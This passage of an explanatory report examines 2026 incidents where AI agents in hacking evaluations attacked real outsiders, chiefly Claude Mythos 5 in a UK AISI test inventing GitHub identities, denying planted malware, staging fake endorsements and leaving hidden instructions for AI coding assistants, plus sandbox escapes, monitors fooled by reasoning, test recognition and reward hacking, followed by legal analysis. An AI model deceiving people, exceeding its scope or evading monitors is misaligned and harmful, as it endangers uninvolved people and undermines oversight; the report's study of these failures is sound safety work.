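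The results best fit an explanation in between. The model had a goal and a plan that required its surroundings to be simulated, and the situation was ambiguous enough for it to keep writing that they were. There may be no definite answer to whether it "really" believed this. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's account of its reasoning.

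Recklessness is easier to establish than biased reasoning because it doesn't depend on settling that question. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it never systematically tested whether it was. A careful person with the same doubt would have checked before publishing, even if they sincerely put the chance at 5%, because a 5% chance of attacking strangers is far too high to accept for a test score. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), by the UK government's researchers, reports a similar gap between judgement and action in another test, in which the model used fake identities against a real person. The model often attacked where, if asked, it said this would cause harm.

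The chain of thought can mislead people who supervise a model as well as those who investigate it afterwards. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to the automated monitor it uses to review its models' work after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

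Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution, though. The monitor flagged the research model only because the model had written that it had harmed a real company. When the monitor saw the commands alone, it found nothing suspicious. Checking each record both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would also have blocked all three attacks almost immediately because the tasks openly asked for hacking, but this makes the classifiers unusable in hacking tests.

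### How newer models behave

To find out how common this behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation and ran several models through them from the start. In the hacking version, the only solution lay outside the task's scope. Mythos 5 did at least one severely harmful thing, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

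This is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on its predecessors, since Opus 4.6 scored 21% and Opus 4.7 scored 22%. Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than like one point on a steady trend. The newer models did better than most older ones in a different test, where a model doing ordinary programming work couldn't finish without trying to get out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. (An older model, Sonnet 4.6, was worse than all of them, at 70%.)

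These rates don't estimate how often the models would attack real systems. Another AI model ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. A model that would stop at the first sign of a real victim could therefore get the same score as one that would dismiss such signs. Telling them apart would require a simulation that even a careful model would believe was real, and Anthropic doesn't yet know how to build one reliably.

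Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs after Anthropic deliberately trained it on tasks where it could cheat. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that rewarding cheating during training contributed to the original attack, though the simulation used only one agent and easy exploits, so it left out much of what happened in the original.

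### What in the training may have caused it

Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and found no single cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 2 to 3% of the model's training episodes late in reinforcement learning. They didn't become more common as training went on, so the rewards probably weren't directly reinforcing them.

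One possible influence is that much of the training takes place in simulations. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application wasn't real. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, on the reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was correct, and no one lost any money. But a model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, and may also have learned that being in a simulation makes harmful actions acceptable.

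The best evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic's decision, which it now regrets, to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without a set of deliberately impossible tasks. These tasks rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic also trained a version with a few of them. The released version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy.

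Anthropic later trained a model from an earlier stage of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such tasks. The model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the earlier stage that both models started from averaged 5.2. Anthropic now thinks the tasks weren't particularly responsible for the laziness, and that leaving them out probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

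## The UK AI Security Institute's test and the fake identities

In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic could partly blame its own four incidents on a prompt that falsely told the models they were offline, but that explanation doesn't apply here because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. In the worst run, Mythos 5 also invented several people and tried to hide what it was doing, which raises the question of what concealment by a model proves.

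### The worst run

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, with the developers' classifiers switched off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts the first agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity by Mythos 5.

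The worst run lasted about 34 hours. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and was making no progress. It searched GitHub for words related to the exercise's theme, found an open-source project, and mistook it for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that the real target is expected to use.

The model created a GitHub account and proposed a change to the project, presenting it as a bug fix. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the model then set up a second account and posed as another person endorsing the change. It emailed both maintainers under invented identities and planted instructions for AI coding assistants. It also left a fake message for the next AI agent to read, stating that the change had been approved.

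Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Mythos 5 denied it from the first account. A summary of its reasoning shows it planned to post support from the second account a few minutes later, so that the comment would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". It repeated the denial from the second account, then used the first to thank the second for its "independent verification". The model also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

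### What stopped the attack

The maintainer refused the change. Another outsider suspected the code was malicious and opened it inside an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, so the attack reached a stranger's computer, but AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic over Tor, an anonymity network that the agent had used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but it shut everything down within an hour of noticing. It concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

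AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had also searched about 40,000 of its old records for attacks it might have missed.

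The failure of this attack is only weak evidence about what a criminal could do with the same model. Mythos 5 put most of its effort into one project, whose maintainer happened to get a warning. A criminal could have the model approach hundreds of projects and would need only one careless maintainer.

### How much the set-up explains

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees that its choices enabled the behaviour. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off the developers' models. That seems unlikely here, since AISI found the problem through its own security alert and published an account that embarrassed AISI.

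The agents couldn't have reached GitHub without internet access, but access alone wasn't enough to cause unsanctioned action. AISI gave access in all 122 runs and found no unsanctioned action in 112 of them.

The task was also hard, and the agent's standing instructions were not to give up if its first approach failed. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, which made it wrongly appear to the agent that there was no solution within the intended scope. An agent that sees no permitted solution has to either fail or break the rules, and OpenAI's agents had reacted badly to impossible tasks a few weeks earlier.

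AISI reports that in some runs the agent went outside its scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the misconfigured prompt can't explain every case. These runs show that a model didn't need to believe the task was impossible before it would target strangers. Difficulty may still have contributed, because an agent can have the right instructions and still be stuck.

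AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or limited what they could do online. The prompt named the networks to attack and some systems to leave alone, but it didn't mention GitHub users. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. The omission is a fault in the test but a weak excuse for the model, since a person hired to test one company's network wouldn't need a written rule against sending malware to somebody else.

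The summaries that replace older parts of long records probably contributed too. In Mythos 5's run, the summary called the maintainers "personas". The model had made this mistake itself, but from then on it read it as part of its notes on the task.

All of these conditions made an attack more likely, and AISI was responsible for most of them. But they also applied to other models, and even Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 of its 43 runs. AISI had to change the conditions and rerun the test to find out how much the model's own choices mattered.

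### Telling the model that its target was real

AISI published the results on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues used a form of resampling. They took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, replaced the misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications.

Some of the clarifications removed or corrected weak evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Others were blunt, with one stating that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets and another that the attack would have consequences for real people.

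The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope. They simulated all outside systems, so nothing reached the internet. They ran the test 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

The clarifications changed the model's answers. With about four of them, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. They did not change its actions. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (A sample of 25 leaves some room for doubt. A model that stopped 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never stopping in 25 runs, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05.)

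The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the maintainers were real and out of scope, and told the model to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. It obeyed the direct order in the other 88%, although it had ignored information that should have led it to the same decision. Anthropic's last-minute reminders of the scope had worked about as well. An explicit ban in AISI's original prompt might have prevented much of the damage, but it would have been a poor substitute for a model that could infer from the available information that it should stop.

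The clarifications worked less well than the single line in Anthropic's experiment stating that a host was live on the public internet. This may be because that line was in the latest output, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary. AISI also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

One weakness of the experiment is that the edited summary still listed the attack on the maintainer among the next steps, so the model was reading contradictory notes. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on scope would normally come from the user or the standing instructions. Both points make the 100% figure a little less damning. But someone who reads that a target is a real, uninvolved person should drop a plan to attack them.

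### Whether the model asked itself the question

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

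Asking a model directly about harm makes it consider something it may not have considered while working, so its answer doesn't show that it knew it was harming someone and didn't care. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In many of the other runs, the model may never have considered whether it was harming anyone.

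That can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5, because it often did consider whether the maintainer was real and got the answer wrong for bad reasons. The researchers listed 15 justifications they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers to this question, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 21% of answers, it noted that the project matched the exercise's theme, even though it had found the project by searching for that theme.

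Every invalid justification favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the model gave more of them as the attack went on. But when Opus 5 reviewed what the model had seen in 25 runs, it judged that the new evidence counted against a link with the exercise in 18 runs and for a link in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic had called biased reasoning in its September assessment. Lack of ability is an unlikely cause, since less capable Claude models made these errors less often. The researchers suspect training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They had no access to the training data, so this remains a guess.

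### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Its first response, in August, had focused on testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October, Anthropic was much more critical of the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

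Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents had changed in the same way. The phrase is also harsher than AISI's August wording, "potentially deceptive behaviours". Anthropic had a commercial reason to choose a milder phrase, so its judgement deserves some weight.

Although published separately, the two investigations support each other less than fully independent ones would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same nine runs as AISI's investigation, and the two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked. AISI has given the records to METR for an independent review, which should be a better check.

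### Better training or recognising a test

AISI also wanted to know whether Mythos 5's behaviour was a one-off. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, and tested eight models on them. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons in the models' chains of thought when they didn't go through with an attack.

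| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
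| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. AISI says it can't tell. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of alignment, which checks whether a model stays within limits, and the newer Claude models wrote this far more often. A model that holds back because it recognises such a test might not hold back in real work.

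A model may attack during a test because it infers that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, in which case the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model infers that someone is checking its restraint and behaves well because of that, as it may.

For recognition alone to lower the attack rate from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise the alignment test in about 99.5% of runs (60% × 0.005 = 0.3%). This rough estimate assumes that it never attacked when it recognised a test and was otherwise as inclined to attack as Mythos 5. Such a high recognition rate is possible, particularly since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, but it seems more likely that training caused part of the drop.

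The size of that part is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's own simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about a third of runs, compared with the 1% or less they scored in the Institute's test. The two tests measured different things, and Anthropic's scenarios could not be solved without going out of scope. Even so, 0.3% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5.1 would attack strangers in real use.

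The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0% to 7% to 32%. GPT-5.5's 0% gives only limited reassurance, because the main reason it gave for not attacking was practical obstacles, and a more capable model can overcome more of them. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that the model attacked more often than its predecessors. But in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% may overestimate how often it would attack real people.

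Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its record in 153 of its 200 runs, and might have attacked more often if it could have worked for longer. The figures also need care because Opus 5, which was itself being tested, simulated the outside world and classified the results, including those of the other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to ignore bad behaviour just because a model has written that it is in a simulation, since models also write this when it is false. They cite an OpenAI finding that its models reasoned this way in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real. Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it attacked real people.

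### What the concealment shows

Mythos 5 denied the malware, edited its earlier activity and invented a supporter. When people hide what they have done, we usually infer that they knew it was wrong, and readers may infer the same about Mythos 5.

The inference is weaker for the model because the concealment was also the next step in its task. The model needed the maintainer to accept the change, and no maintainer would knowingly accept malware. An agent that didn't know it was doing anything wrong would still deny the accusation if a denial made success more likely. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and notes that nobody had told the agent to deceive.

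The remark about timing the second account's comment shows that the model predicted how people would react and planned to mislead them. In that sense the deception was deliberate, not a clumsy error or a misunderstanding of the code. The incident is still accidental overreach, because no person wanted it.

But the timing of a comment doesn't show whether the model thought the maintainer was a real person. Companies hire security testers to send their staff fake phishing emails, so those testers lie with permission. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it may have treated its own lies as permitted in the same way. AISI wrote in August that the evidence on what the agent understood was mixed. The October replays are more informative than the lies because the researchers controlled what the model had been told, and it attacked anyway.

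In AISI's account, the model tried to deceive the maintainers, other GitHub users and GitHub itself, but its plan for the second account was in reasoning that AISI could inspect. In the incident where Mythos 5 published a malicious package, nobody challenged it while it worked, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what it had done. The model seems to have hidden things when a person was preventing it from getting the flag.

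Hiding the attack from AISI would have been stronger evidence that the model recognised a limit, because AISI had set the task and was entitled to know how the agent was doing it. Even that wouldn't have been conclusive, because deception can also serve the task, as it did when OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer.

A cleaner test would be to observe what a model does once deception no longer helps it, for example after telling it that somebody else has found the flag. A model that had lied only to get the flag would have no reason to keep up the lie, though it might not bother to correct it either. The replays offer a hint, because models that gave up the attack typically left in place what they had already done to the maintainer, including a public post with hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

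## What computer-crime law counts as intent

A person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would have committed a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. A model can't commit a crime, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Whether anyone is guilty therefore depends on what the people involved intended or knew.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both require more than carelessness. A laboratory can therefore cause a serious break-in by running a test badly and still not commit the offence.

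### Four states of mind

Suppose an engineer, Ana, starts a hacking test, and the agent gets out and breaks into a clinic's booking system. Criminal lawyers would describe her state of mind in one of four ways:

- Purpose: Ana wants the agent to get into the clinic's system.
- Knowledge: Ana only wants a test score, but she is practically certain that the agent will enter the clinic's system to get it.
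- Recklessness: Ana knows there is a serious risk that the agent will break into somebody's system, and she runs the test anyway without a good enough reason.
- Negligence: Ana never thinks about the risk, but a reasonably careful engineer would have.

Recklessness requires Ana to be aware of the risk, while negligence doesn't. If she says she never thought about it, a prosecutor needs evidence that she did, such as an alert she opened or a message she answered.

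### What the two acts require

| Offence | US act | UK act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding it, and obtaining information | Making a computer do something in order to gain access, knowing that the access is unauthorised |
| Intentional damage | Knowingly sending code or commands and intentionally causing damage without authorisation | Doing something to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, in order to impair it |
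| Reckless damage | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage | Doing something to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, while reckless about impairing it |
| Damage without fault | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | No equivalent |

The US act covers practically any computer connected to the internet and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. A person can commit the UK access offence without obtaining anything or even gaining access.

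Under both acts, recklessness applies only to the damage. The person must still have intended the access (in the US) or known that the act was unauthorised (in the UK). If Ana recklessly releases an agent and it wrecks the clinic's system, she has probably not committed the reckless-damage offence, because she did not intend any access to that system. If she is practically certain that the agent will get in, US law is less clear. A Senate committee explained in 1986 that "intentional" meant a person's conscious objective, which fits wanting a break-in better than expecting one.

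### Authorisation after Van Buren

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a bad reason is not enough. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. His login was valid, but the department's rules allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he hadn't broken the act. It compared the test to asking whether a gate is up or down, but left open whether a written policy can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can.

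Most of the 2026 break-ins are easy to classify under this test. An agent that uses someone else's leaked credentials to enter a private database has gone through a closed gate. The fake GitHub accounts that Mythos 5 created during the UK test are harder, because anyone can open an account and the model mainly broke the site's rules.

Legally, the computer owner's permission is what matters. A test's scope records what the laboratory allowed, which is useful evidence of what its staff intended. But if OpenAI had put Hugging Face in scope without asking Hugging Face, the break-in would have been a crime by OpenAI's staff.

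A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity raises a closer question about permission. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) asks whether an AI company commits a federal crime when its agent shops on Amazon for a customer who wants it to, but against Amazon's wishes. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that an appeals court found on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on a claim. The finding doesn't help OpenAI much, since no Hugging Face account holder had asked OpenAI's agents to act for them.

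### An attacker, a laboratory and an evaluator

An attacker who directs a model is the simplest case. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign chose their targets and approved the break-ins, so they had the required purpose. Using Claude made no more difference than using any other tool. Under the UK act, the intent need not be directed at a particular computer, so an attacker can't escape liability by leaving the choice of victim to the agent. If the attacker asks for a copy of some files and the agent also wipes the server, the offence of reckless damage applies as designed, because the attacker meant to get in.

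Lawyers disagree about how computer-crime law applies to a laboratory whose test escapes containment. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the CFAA requires intent and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), considered it too early to say whether anyone had broken the law. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) take the strictest view in *AI Gone Rogue*, arguing that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off in an environment connected to outside networks.

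They explain well why such a test might be reckless, but not how OpenAI's staff intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers, which the same offence also requires. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), and Schneier also asks how OpenAI's experiment differs from the one in that case. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread across the internet and crashed many computers. He hadn't meant to crash them, but the court upheld his conviction because the offence didn't require intent to cause damage. But Morris wrote and released his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox, though a leaky one, to keep them away from other people's computers.

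Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. Porsche had meant to send the update. Neither case involved a company that didn't want its software to reach the victim. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

UK law seems similar. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the access offence requires intent, which appears to be missing here. The firm sees a possible gap in the law, because releasing a system recklessly or negligently may not be an offence even if the system does real harm.

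An evaluator who deliberately gives an agent internet access doesn't necessarily intend it to break into strangers' computers, though they look more blameworthy than one who leaves a connection open by mistake. AISI wanted its agents to attack a simulated network, which it was entitled to let them do. Allowing access on purpose matters more for recklessness, because an evaluator who deliberately connects a hacking agent to the internet can hardly claim not to have thought about the connection. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it found the problem. When The Record published *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the Cabinet Office had not answered a question about whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences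 under the Computer Misuse Act.

### Whether warnings turn an accident into recklessness

A court wouldn't recognise the model as having a mental state, so the agents' written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits can't count as the missing intent. It might show what a human monitor could have learned by reading it in time. US law generally attributes to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. English law has traditionally required the intent to be held by someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", though Parliament has been widening that test to cover senior managers.

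OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym, published on 11 May with OpenAI researchers among its authors. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because the model had captured the other 90 through a different vulnerability from the one assigned. That was a warning that agents would take unintended routes, but a weaker one that they would attack outsiders, since using another flaw in the target is much less serious than leaving the sandbox.

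The alert of 27 June is better evidence of recklessness, because OpenAI's responders saw that agents were reaching other parts of the network and still advised that the test could continue. A prosecutor would have to show that the responders recognised a serious risk to outsiders and had no adequate reason to accept it. Ana is in a worse position if her agents entered another system before the clinic's.

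Even strong warnings wouldn't turn a reckless test into intentional access. They could help show knowledge if staff became practically certain that a break-in would follow. Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is generally wilfully blind if they believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Failing to pass an alert on to senior managers isn't wilful blindness by itself.

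Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because a documented analysis can be a defence against a claim of recklessness. The same document would prove that the company knew about the risk, so it helps only if the reasons for going ahead were good. Mishcon de Reya expects the publicity about Hugging Face to make it harder for the next laboratory to plead ignorance.

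### Investigations and lawsuits

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its role, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* that the UK government was looking into the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. No criminal charge under either act appears to have followed by early December.

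In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump told prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think this exposes companies to new liability. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it can't change what prosecutors must prove under the CFAA.

The civil cases rely mostly on California law. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the state's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes somebody else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The wording about causing access fits agents well, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its suit alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's employees or officers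 (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't blame its agents, but the law doesn't establish that anybody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

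Because LASST wasn't the victim, it must also show an injury of its own. It says its injury is the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing people about the incident. That seems a weak basis for such an important case. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff but hasn't sued. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November on claims that don't require the state to prove that anyone meant the agents to break in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", meaning that the company knew it was developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use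 a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models that it knew were dangerous. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators, the penalty would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each customer who relied on one. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting its tests would probably matter more than the penalty.

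Four nonprofits filed a wider suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. If a court accepts that such incidents are common, AI labs will find it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

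### Duties to report an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. Their thresholds are high:

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | August 2025 for these models |
| Incidents covered | Loss of control, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
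| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents falsified some records and evaded controls, but deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue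 about whether that exception applies. Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not have triggered California's duty.

The EU's category of fundamental rights might include a serious breach of personal data, such as Opus 4.7's copying of user records. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the rest ran on one already on the market, so it isn't obvious how the duty would apply. AISI had no duty under either law because it doesn't develop the models it tests.

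Neither law would have given Hugging Face the agents' records. A California report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state can share the report with other agencies, but the public can't obtain it through a records request. The EU's AI Office can demand further documents from a developer, but it must protect confidential information. Victims have no general right to see those documents.

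EU data-protection law generally gives an organisation that controls personal data 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, so a company hacked by an agent may have to report first, despite having the least evidence of why the hack happened. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face spent five days believing it was under criminal attack.

Subpoenas also have limits for investigators. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Xinhua's description of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more incidents. A duty to preserve the agents' logs and share the relevant ones with each victim would help much more than a short report to a state office.

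### For and against strict liability

Under strict liability, a laboratory would pay for the harm its escaped agents caused even if it had been careful. Courts already apply similar rules to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Supporters argue that the laboratory chooses to run the test and benefits from it, while outsiders can't refuse the risk. LASST makes a related complaint that OpenAI leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Victims would also no longer need to prove what engineers had known, which is hard when the laboratory holds most of the evidence.

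Strict liability also affects whether a laboratory runs a test at all. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm to outsiders, an expected cost of $1 million. (All these figures are invented.) Better containment costs $600,000 and cuts the chance to 0.5%, leaving an expected cost of $250,000. A laboratory should pay for the containment, since it prevents $750,000 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, that makes it careful enough to owe nothing for the harm that remains:

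- cost to the laboratory under negligence: $600,000
- cost to the laboratory under strict liability: $600,000 + $250,000 = $850,000

If the laboratory values the test at $700,000, it will run it under negligence but not under strict liability. Strict liability gives the better result if nobody else benefits, because the test's full cost exceeds its value.

But other people often benefit from safety tests. If this one also gave the public $500,000 worth of knowledge about a dangerous model, its total value would be $1.2 million and it should go ahead. Strict liability would stop the test unless somebody paid the laboratory for the public benefit. The problem is worse for a public evaluator like AISI, which earns nothing from selling the model.

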